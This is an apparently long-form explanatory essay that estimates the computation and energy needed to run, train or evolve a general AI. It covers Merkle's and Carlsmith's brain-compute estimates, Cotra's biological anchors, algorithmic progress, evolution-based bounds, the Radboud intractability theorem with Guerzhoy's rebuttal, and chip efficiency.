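Merkle then scaled up from the retina, which biologists understand fairly well. About a million nerve fibres leave the eye, and each carries the result of a simple calculation comparing the centre of a small patch of the image with its surroundings. He assumed 100 additions per comparison and 100 comparisons a second for each fibre, so the whole retina does about 10¹⁰ additions a second. The brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, which suggests 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second.

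His last estimate used energy. A nerve impulse travels along an insulated fibre in jumps of about a millimetre, and each jump discharges and recharges a stretch of membrane that behaves like a small capacitor. With a capacitance of 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and a voltage of 0.11, the energy per jump is

½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules

A brain that spends 10 watts on signalling can therefore power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. To convert jumps into synaptic operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses. He estimated one synapse per millimetre, because people recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, and in that time a signal travels roughly 100 millimetres and can cross at most 100 synapses.

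Ralph Merkle concluded that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations per second. The range is wide partly because the estimates count different operations, and an addition in the retina involves more computation than a single synaptic event.

### Carlsmith's four methods

The fullest study is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating that power.

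The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to perform the same tasks. Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and that each receives a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals per second. One FLOP per signal at the low end gives 10¹³ FLOP/s. Fifty FLOP per signal at the high end, to allow for learning and more complicated cells, gives 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds this range plausible and thinks the arguments for lower numbers are stronger than for higher ones.

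The functional method estimates the computation needed to match a part of the brain whose job machines can already approximate, then scales up to the whole brain. Merkle did this with the retina. Carlsmith also used the visual cortex, which he compared with computer vision. He gives these results less weight because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does, and because the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain. He treats the vision comparison as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells imply higher numbers, which he trusts even less.

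The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the computation required. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A 20-watt brain can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If a machine needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, it needs at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, although several of the experts he spoke to were confident in it.

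The communication method infers the brain's computing capacity from how much information its cells can send one another. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and did not vet the estimates.

These methods disagree largely because they measure different quantities. Merkle's energy estimate is based on the energy a nerve impulse actually uses, 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, whereas the limit method uses the physical minimum, which is more than a million times smaller. The limit method therefore gives a ceiling, near 10²² FLOP/s, which is compatible with a true requirement of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

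Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He cautions that these probabilities are his own judgment, that neuroscientists have no consensus, and that his choice of experts may have favoured lower numbers.

### How much biology to include by default

Carlsmith and the advocates of detailed simulation disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Some of the experts he interviewed start with simple models of neurons and add detail only when they see strong evidence that it matters. Others start with the full complexity of the cell and want proof before they leave anything out. Stiefel and Coggan take the second approach, and neuroscientists don't yet know enough to settle the matter.

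Even if a simplified model of a neuron captures everything important, nobody is likely to prove it soon. The tiny worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real animal across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, whose workings engineers know completely. The methods revealed interesting patterns but failed to give a useful description of how the chip processes information.

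But neuroscientists can wait for proof, while anyone estimating energy use now has to rely on the likely answer. Carlsmith makes this distinction, and it is a good reason to prefer his range to a worst case. Like Sandberg, he accepts that a machine need not work the way a brain does. His figures are therefore evidence that a certain amount of computation would be enough, though a cleverer method might need much less.

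### The power for one copy

Taking 10¹² FLOP per joule as the efficiency of a current AI chip, the running power follows directly.

| Computation (FLOP/s) | Basis | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10 W | A human brain |
| 10¹⁵ | More likely than not enough, according to Carlsmith | 1 kW | A small electric heater |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of the mechanistic range | 100 kW | A fast charger for electric cars |
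| 10²¹ | Carlsmith gives under 10% to needing more | 1 GW | A large nuclear reactor |

Even the system in the last row would use only 0.03% of the world's electricity. A system that needs its own power station would be too expensive for most jobs, but it would not harm the planet. A single copy would release 1 watt of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface only if it needed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s, half a million times Carlsmith's highest figure.

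The power figures in the table are for chips that calculate all the time. Carlsmith makes the same simplification and warns that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain-sized simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synapse strengths, so his program regenerated the anatomy at every time step. If a general AI used its chips at about 1% of their peak, as the *CerebroSim* run did, it could need up to 100 times the power in the table. The 10¹⁵ system would then draw up to 100 kW and the 10²¹ system up to 100 GW, or 3% of the world's electricity.

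Computers in Carlsmith's range already existed when he wrote. By his figures, a single Nvidia V100 chip performed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and the Fugaku supercomputer 4 × 10¹⁷. But nobody had the software for general AI, and in modern AI most of the software comes from training.

### From running a model to training it

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his work to estimate the computation needed for training. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. General AI is defined by ability rather than impact, so her figures apply to it only roughly.

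Cotra compared training with several biological processes, which she called anchors. The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the training run. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra then raised the estimate a thousandfold, partly because evolution may equip babies with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, and partly because AI models need much more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, had 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

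That gave a median of 10²⁷ FLOP. She raised it again, to about 10²⁸, by ruling out amounts of computation that companies could easily have bought already. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of around a million dollars, and she reasoned that if a little more computation would have produced an economic revolution, some company would have paid for it.

Her neural-network anchors give more weight to how AI models actually learn. They use this formula:

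training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation for each "subjective second", the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second. She used 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central figure for the brain.
- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. She estimated about 3 × 10¹⁴ from the usual ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks.
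- K × P^α is the number of training examples. The constants K and α come from measurements of how the need for data grows with the size of a model, and α is about 0.8.
- H is the effective horizon length, which the research institute Epoch AI explains as roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse.

The horizon, H, is the hardest to estimate. It can be around a second for a model that predicts the next word, because the model gets feedback on every word, whereas a model that has to learn how to master a new profession might need months of experience before anyone can tell whether it has improved. Cotra therefore tried three ranges, with medians of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year.

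The median for the short horizon is 10³¹ FLOP. Dividing by F gives 10¹⁵ subjective seconds, or about 30 million years of experience, which is a million times as much as a person has by age 32. The other two horizons multiply this experience by roughly a thousand and by roughly a million or more.

### What the training estimates mean for energy

The table converts Cotra's medians into energy, again at 10¹² FLOP per joule. It leaves out her evolution anchor, which she weighted at 10%, and the 10% chance she gave that the true figure is higher than any anchor. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as there are bytes in human DNA.

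| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Cotra's weight | Energy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 0.01 EJ | 0.01% of a year's world electricity |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 10 EJ | 10% of a year's world electricity |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3,000 EJ | 5 years of world energy use |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 30,000 EJ | 50 years of world energy use |
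| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 10⁸ EJ | 170,000 years of world energy use |

These numbers are the best support so far for the energy argument. Spread over ten years, a run at the medium-horizon median would draw 95 TW, five times the world's energy use. If gas plants supplied it, energy-related carbon emissions would rise about elevenfold for a decade. The long-horizon run would devastate the planet, because it would draw about 320,000 TW over ten years, and 220,000 TW of waste heat would eventually bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C.

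Cotra's figures describe how much computation training would take with the algorithms of 2020. She used them to estimate how long it would take for better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets to make that training feasible. According to Epoch AI, she capped spending on a single run at 1% of the output of the largest national economy. She therefore assumed that a more expensive run would not happen until its cost fell.

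The estimates are also extremely sensitive to H. In one of Cotra's models, the average horizon depends on a fraction q, which nobody has measured. A fraction q of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on, up to skills that take decades. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. That is about 150,000 times longer, and the energy for training rises by the same factor.

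### Where actual training runs have got to

Training runs have grown much larger since Cotra wrote. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP. Google's language model PaLM, from 2022, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ by Epoch AI's figures, more than the raw 10²⁴ of a human lifetime. Companies rarely publish these numbers now, but outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ and GPT-4.5, from 2025, at more than 10²⁶.

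Training compute has not grown steadily from one model to the next. GPT-5 probably took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, less than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI got some of the improvement by letting the model compute for longer before it answers. This shifts part of the energy use from training the model to running it.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviews how Cotra's forecast has fared. He draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data and found that the computation available for the largest runs grows about 3.6 times a year. At that rate, the largest run would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025 to close to 10²⁷ by late 2026, though this is an extrapolation and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would match Cotra's lifetime median before she raised it to 10²⁸, and would be one ten-thousandth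 of the short-horizon median.

Cotra's horizon measures how long it takes to judge a change during training, which is different from the length of a task that a finished model can complete. Alexander treats the two as the same when he argues that the short-horizon anchor has been ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without having become general AI. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word, which has a very short horizon, and they now complete tasks that take people hours. That looks more like evidence for Cotra's suggestion that skills learned over short horizons may transfer to longer ones. If so, the figures for medium and long horizons are probably too high.

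### Getting the same result from less computation

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, through better network designs, data or training methods. This algorithmic progress is the part of Cotra's forecast that went most wrong. She assumed that the computation needed for a given result would fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year, but the factor was 3.0 according to the Epoch AI figures that Crox used.

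Cotra's main evidence came from image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had retrained the best image classifiers of 2012 to 2019 and found that the newest needed 44 times less computation to match the oldest, a halving about every 16 months. An earlier survey of six other fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate than the image results showed because researchers can improve quickly on a narrow test with a clear score, and she doubted that progress on a transformative system would be as fast. She said she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of her model.

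Alexander's explanation for the error is that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Researchers have already made the obvious improvements on an easy task, while a hard task leaves room for many more. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that no single rate applies to every task, so the factor of 3.0 a year for language models may not hold for whatever general AI turns out to require.

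The energy depends heavily on the choice of rate. The table below starts from the medium-horizon median in 2020 and keeps chip efficiency fixed at 10¹² FLOP per joule.

| Yearly reduction in computation | Training energy in 2020 (EJ) | In 2026 (EJ) | In 2030 (EJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 1.3 times, roughly Cotra's assumption | 30,000 | 6,200 | 2,200 |
| 1.7 times, as in image recognition | 30,000 | 1,300 | 170 |
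| 3.0 times, Epoch AI's figure | 30,000 | 41 | 0.5 |

If training efficiency improves 3.0 times a year, a run that would have taken 50 years of world energy use in 2020 would take about 25 days of it in 2026, and about half a percent of a year's world electricity by 2030. At 1.3 times a year, the same run would still take nearly four years of world energy use in 2030. An energy figure for training a general AI therefore means little without a date and an assumed rate of progress. An estimate that assumes training methods won't improve can be wrong by a factor of a thousand within six or seven years.

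Progress at this rate can't continue forever, because some computation will always be needed. It also doesn't reduce the industry's energy use, because developers have put the savings into more capable models. The computation used in their largest training runs has grown even as each unit of computation has achieved more.

Later forecasters have mostly changed these growth rates and kept the anchors. In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which allowed for AI systems speeding up AI research, gave 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the result was 2030. Alexander reports that removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest guesses cancel out.

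### Nobody knows the true requirement

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more basic criticism, which better estimates of growth rates do not resolve. He thought the anchors had little to do with how much computation AI would need, and he expected people to find new methods that a trend line couldn't predict. Averaging several guesses reduces error only if each one has some connection with the quantity being estimated. If the extreme guesses happen to cancel out, that is no evidence that the middle one is right.

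Nobody has built a general AI, so nobody has measured how much computation one needs, and no theory gives the answer. This is the strongest objection to all the numbers above, including Carlsmith's.

This uncertainty particularly weakens the claim that energy makes general AI impossible. Defending that claim requires showing that the minimum computation needed, across all possible methods, is more than the world can power. Neither Carlsmith nor Cotra provides such a minimum. Their methods yield amounts that would probably be enough, and Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that it is necessary. A figure such as 10³⁸ FLOP applies to only one method, as does the amount of computation needed to simulate a brain in detail.

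This doesn't do much to support the view that general AI will need little energy. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s assumes that the software already exists, and a machine that runs on 1 kW is of no use if finding its software takes more energy than anyone can supply. Cotra gave a 10% chance that training would require more computation than any of her anchors. She said that 25% would also be defensible, but she saw no good case for 50%. The falling cost of training language models is encouraging, but it measures progress towards abilities those models already have, and the abilities they still lack may be harder to train.

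## Repeating evolution, and the argument that learning is intractable

Evolution is the only process known to have produced human intelligence, so one way to get a general AI would be to simulate evolution on a computer. Cotra's highest anchor for the computation needed is about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Running that much computation on current chips would take enough energy to boil the oceans dry 27 times. The Radboud group's argument that learning human-like abilities from data is intractable could imply even larger figures.

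### How Cotra counted evolution's computation

The evolution anchor treats all the computation nervous systems have done since they first appeared as one long training run. The French organisation Centre Sécurité IA describes the basic idea as multiplying the number of animals that have ever lived by the computation each brain performed in its lifetime.

Nobody knows those numbers, so Cotra used rough averages. She assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. Together they performed about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10,000 FLOP/s each. Animals have had neurons for roughly a billion years, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds:

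10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

A billion years is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but the other two inputs are far less certain than that.

Very small animals performed nearly all of this computation. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, almost as much as all the worms. But there were no people for nearly all of that billion years, and only a few million until farming began.

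### The energy for one rerun

At 10¹² FLOP per joule, 10⁴¹ FLOP takes 10²⁹ joules, which is 27 times the 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules needed to boil the oceans dry. The Earth would take about 26,000 years to absorb 10²⁹ joules from sunlight, people would take about 170 million years to use it at the present rate, and the Sun gives it off in less than five minutes.

If the run were spread over a century, it would draw 32 million TW, about 260 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The Earth's surface would then reach nearly 900 °C under the simple heat balance. The run would have to last about six million years to keep its waste heat down to 1 watt per square metre. Chips would have to become about a billion times more efficient for the run to use no more electricity than the world does in one year.

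So the strongest wording of the claim is literally true of this method, because rerunning evolution neuron by neuron on today's chips within a human lifetime would destroy the planet's surface.

### Counting neurons instead of animals

Shulman and Bostrom made an earlier estimate from the number of neurons in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, they would have 10²⁴ in total. This figure is deliberately high, because most small insects have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom then multiplied it by ten to include birds, mammals, reptiles and small crustaceans, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons.

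Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s with a very simple model and 1.2 million with the Hodgkin–Huxley model. Dividing the cell into many compartments multiplies that by 1,000 to 10,000, while treating groups of neurons as single units could cut the simple figure by a factor of 100 to 1,000. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer would also have to run a billion times faster than nature. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that this would require 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s.

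The low end of the published range looks a thousand times too low, because even at one FLOP/s per neuron, running 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than real time takes 10³⁴ FLOP/s. Earth couldn't supply the power in either case. Even the published low end would draw 10 million TW for a year, about 80 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and the high end would need the output of about 260,000 Suns.

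### Is the evolution figure an upper bound?

Cotra treats the evolution anchor as an upper bound on the computation needed and expects the true amount to be many orders of magnitude lower. If a blind search of this size found human intelligence once, another search of the same size should find it again, and a better method should need less computation.

Evolution was a wasteful way to produce intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that selection wasn't directed at intelligence. Much of it went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often worked against it, and an animal that is likely to die young gains little from being able to learn. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Engineers could avoid all of this, and they wouldn't have to reinvent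 the chemistry of living cells, because computers run on electricity.

Nobody knows how much this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cutting Cotra's figure by five orders of magnitude leaves about 1,700 years of world energy use, which is still far out of reach. Cutting it by ten leaves 10 EJ, or a tenth of a year's world electricity. Cutting it by 25 leaves 10,000 joules, enough to run a small electric heater for ten seconds. That is too little to be believable, so the largest saving makes sense only for much more detailed simulations. At the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, a one-year run takes 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Cutting that by 25 orders of magnitude leaves 3 × 10²⁶, about the size of training runs that companies have already done.

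The 10⁴¹ figure may also be too low to be a true upper bound. Nuño Sempere objected that the animals would need a simulated world to live in, which would take computation too. The extra computation might be small, though. A commenter on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra* suggested one graphics card for each human-sized creature, or about 10 billion cards. At the comment's figure of 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per card, this would increase Cotra's 10²⁵ FLOP/s by only 50%.

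Others want a far more realistic simulation. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects the main criticisms, including Ege Erdil's estimate, based on thermodynamics, that simulating the whole Earth would take 10⁴⁵ FLOP, and another estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating it molecule by molecule. At current efficiency, 10⁶⁰ FLOP would take several times the energy contained in the Sun's mass. Shulman and Bostrom, however, doubt that copying nature as closely as possible is the best way to evolve intelligence. They expect an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning to work better, and AI programs already learn in simple worlds such as games.

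Luck is harder to account for. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, because otherwise it would not exist. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. If the Earth was very lucky, a single rerun of evolution would probably fail, and someone would have to simulate many planets. Erdil's version of this criticism raises the estimate by up to a factor of a million.

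Shulman and Bostrom find that the answer depends on unsettled questions about what people can infer from their own existence. One common set of assumptions supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. Under the main alternatives, intelligence could still be extremely hard to evolve, although the evidence rules out many specific reasons why it might be. They conclude that evolution should still make people more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

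*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor* instead estimates evolution's computation from the energy that living things used, converting it into FLOP as if every animal computed as efficiently as a human. Most animals probably compute less efficiently, so the estimates should be too high. They are 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP based on the calories animals consumed and 6 × 10⁴⁰ based on the energy their brains used, both a little below Cotra's figure. This gives some support to Cotra's figure for the computation done by nervous systems, but it doesn't address the objections about luck or the environment.

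The table converts these estimates into energy at 10¹² FLOP per joule.

| Version | FLOP | Energy (joules) | Times it could boil the oceans dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as published | 3 × 10³⁸ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.09 |
| Bound from calories | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 5 |
| Bound from brain energy | 6 × 10⁴⁰ | 6 × 10²⁸ | 16 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 10²⁹ | 27 |
| Whole Earth, thermodynamic estimate | 10⁴⁵ | 10³³ | 270,000 |
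| Cotra's anchor with a millionfold allowance for luck | 10⁴⁷ | 10³⁵ | 27 million |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 3 × 10³⁹ | 850 billion |

### Why AI training doesn't need this search

All of these figures are based on blind search, which today's training methods don't use. Evolution changes genes at random and keeps whatever survives, so an animal's whole life provides little more information than its number of offspring. Gradient descent, which is used to train nearly all modern AI models, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the model's error, then adjusts all of them at once.

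Calculating those directions takes roughly twice as much computation as running the model on the same data. Finding them by trial and error, one parameter at a time, would take an extra run for every parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, the first method takes about three runs' worth of computation in total, and the second takes about a trillion. Evolution tests many mutations in parallel, so its disadvantage is probably smaller, but still very large. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thought evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he would cut the weight on Cotra's evolution anchor from 10% to 3%.

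Gradient descent does need some help that evolution didn't need. Someone has to choose the network's design and supply a measure of error for training to reduce. If the right design is very hard to find, the search for it could take a lot of computation. One criticism in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Jennifer Lin, is that Cotra leaves this search out.

Still, companies have trained fluent language models with about 10²⁶ FLOP, 10¹⁵ times less than the evolution anchor. These models learned from text that people wrote, so they got some of the results of evolution without repeating it. Developers have no reason to give up that advantage and start again from simple animals such as worms.

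### The learning problem in the Radboud paper

Learning from human data is only a shortcut if it can produce human-like abilities. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that it can't in practice. They are arguing against the belief that general AI is inevitable and close. They use AGI to mean a system with human-like or human-level cognition, which they formalize as a system that behaves approximately as people do. Behaving as people do is different from being able to do the full range of intellectual work, since a machine could do a person's job by methods no person would use.

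They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any machine-learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She also has perfect data, consisting of as many examples as she likes of a situation and what a person did in it. She has to find a program that responds to situations as people might. The formal version, which they call AI-by-Learning, has these parts:

- D is the distribution from which the examples come.
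- n is the length, in bits, of the description of a situation.
- K is the maximum length of the program.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s.

The task is to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

where |B_s| ÷ |B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 ÷ nᵈ for some fixed d. Suppose that people might do any of 4 things out of 1,000 in each situation, that n is 100 and that the margin is 1 ÷ n². Guessing succeeds 0.4% of the time, so a program that succeeds 0.41% of the time is good enough. The engineer doesn't even have to find such a program every time, only with a probability that isn't negligible.

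Van Rooij and her colleagues also assume that a suitable program exists and allow that it may run quickly. Their result is therefore about the computation needed to find a general AI, which corresponds to the energy used in training. It sets no minimum on the energy the finished system would use.

### The theorem and its proof

The Ingenia Theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. More precisely, van Rooij and colleagues claim that the learning problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

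The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples, each a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to decide which. This sounds easy because the two cases are so different, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that it is intractable. The proof then goes as follows:

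1. Suppose that someone has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the examples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples, repeat the whole process a number of times, and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

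The learning method should find a program that beats chance when a perfect program exists, and it can't when no program beats chance. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so the fast learning method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI made in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human until someone tests it rigorously. They also argue against building the mind one ability at a time. If engineers could make and join the parts quickly, they would have a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

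### From "intractable" to running out of resources

In Radboud University's press release about the paper, Guest said that "we'd run out of natural resources". This turns a theorem about computation into a claim about the physical world, but the paper's main text contains no energy figure. According to the main text, scaling up to situations of human complexity would take an astronomical amount of resources, such as time and number of samples.

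The theorem doesn't give an energy figure either. Suppose learning took 2ⁿ steps and each step used as much energy as one FLOP. At n = 100, learning would take 1.3 × 10¹⁸ joules, about 1% of the world's annual electricity. At n = 140, it would take enough energy to boil the oceans dry nearly 400 times. With exponential growth, a modest increase in n can therefore turn a manageable problem into an impossible one. If the learning problem grew like this, Guest's statement would be reasonable.

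But the theorem rules out only polynomial growth, and some functions, such as n raised to the power log₂ n, grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. At n = 100, that function gives about 2 × 10¹³ steps, or 20 joules, and at n = 140 about 2,000 joules. The theorem doesn't establish how fast the number of steps grows or what value of n corresponds to human life, and an energy estimate requires both.

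### Guerzhoy's reply

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof is about a different problem from the one van Rooij and her colleagues describe, because it uses D in a different sense. They explain D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly, because the learning method has to work on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method might therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail on those examples.

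Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and the images people see contain objects made of parts. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce. Computer scientists have broadly accepted this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984, and it doesn't prevent fast methods from learning particular patterns.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "AGI" in the proof with image recognition on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network that classified them well.

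Guerzhoy's other example is deciding whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. A computer can learn to do this for images of any size, but the argument would "prove" that task intractable too. This is a decisive objection to the proof as it stands. It holds even if a defender replies that ImageNet is a narrow task and that the theorem is about performance as situations become more complex.

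The underlying mistake is to treat the worst case as typical. The satisfiability problem, SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for a set of variables meets a list of conditions. It is among the hardest problems in its family, yet a computer can solve it quickly whenever each condition involves only two variables. Showing that a particular case is hard therefore requires examining that case.

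### Could the proof be repaired?

The most promising defence starts from how general human thinking is. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that people can deal with an unlimited range of situations, and that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If so, human behaviour might include patterns as hard to learn as the ones in the proof. For example, someone could encrypt a message by hand, and no learning method could predict the result without the key.

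Guerzhoy doubts that this is enough. People have small working memories, so they write down intermediate steps, and data that include those steps may be much easier to learn from. If the data hide the steps, or the encryption key, the task is impossible but also uninteresting, because another person couldn't do it either. And if people mostly follow procedures already written as computer code, a system could learn them from the code. Repairing the proof would require defining human-like behaviour exactly and showing that the unlearnable part matters.

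The argument that learning is intractable would also have to account for inductive bias, which is the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. No method is best at every problem, but a method can suit the problem it faces. For example, the structure of convolutional networks, the kind that succeeded on ImageNet, suits photographs. According to the Dutch-studies website Neerlandistiek's summary of a talk by van Rooij (2024), the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Choosing a good bias means making such an assumption, although nobody knows whether a good enough bias exists for general AI.

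Van Rooij and her colleagues call their result a lower bound on the real difficulty, because their imaginary engineer has better data than any real engineer and a very easy target. Guerzhoy answers that they made the engineer's problem easier in those ways but may have made it much harder by requiring the method to work on any distribution, in which case the bound doesn't show how hard the real problem is.

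Language models are another reason to doubt the intractability argument. Predicting the next word is a small version of AI-by-Learning, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the behaviour. Current models do this far better than chance. Van Rooij and her colleagues would say that decoys also produce impressive performance, and they cite studies in which AI systems fail careful tests. Those failures are evidence that the systems differ from people, but not that the energy needed to fix them grows beyond any possible supply.

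Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an objection from evolution. The Earth is a physical system that produced beings with human-level language. If that were intractable for any physical process, then either the accepted view about hard problems is wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This objection is weaker than the ImageNet one because the theorem is about learning from human data, and evolution had none. It also leaves open the possibility that the Earth was very lucky.

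Van Rooij and Guest remain critical of AI as a model of the mind. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* reports on a later paper in which they warn researchers against using AI in place of human thought. Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and accepts that engineers may never find a learning method good enough for general AI. If they don't, it could be because they lack the right idea, in which case more energy wouldn't necessarily help.

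## Energy per computation in today's chips and at the physical limit

At full speed, a leading AI chip of 2026 does about 10¹³ eight-bit operations per joule. In real use, counting the energy used by the rest of the data centre, it does between 3 × 10¹¹ and 1.4 × 10¹². The earlier tables use 10¹² FLOP per joule, which is therefore a reasonable round number. The physical limit is about three million times the chip's full-speed figure.

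### Where the energy goes

A chip calculates by switching transistors on and off. Each switch charges or discharges a small capacitance and uses roughly ½CV² of energy, the formula Merkle applied to nerve fibres. Smaller transistors have less capacitance and can run at lower voltages, so each switch uses less energy. Using shorter numbers also saves energy. To multiply two whole numbers, a circuit multiplies every bit of one by every bit of the other, as in long multiplication. That takes 1,024 small products for two 32-bit numbers and 64 for two 8-bit numbers.

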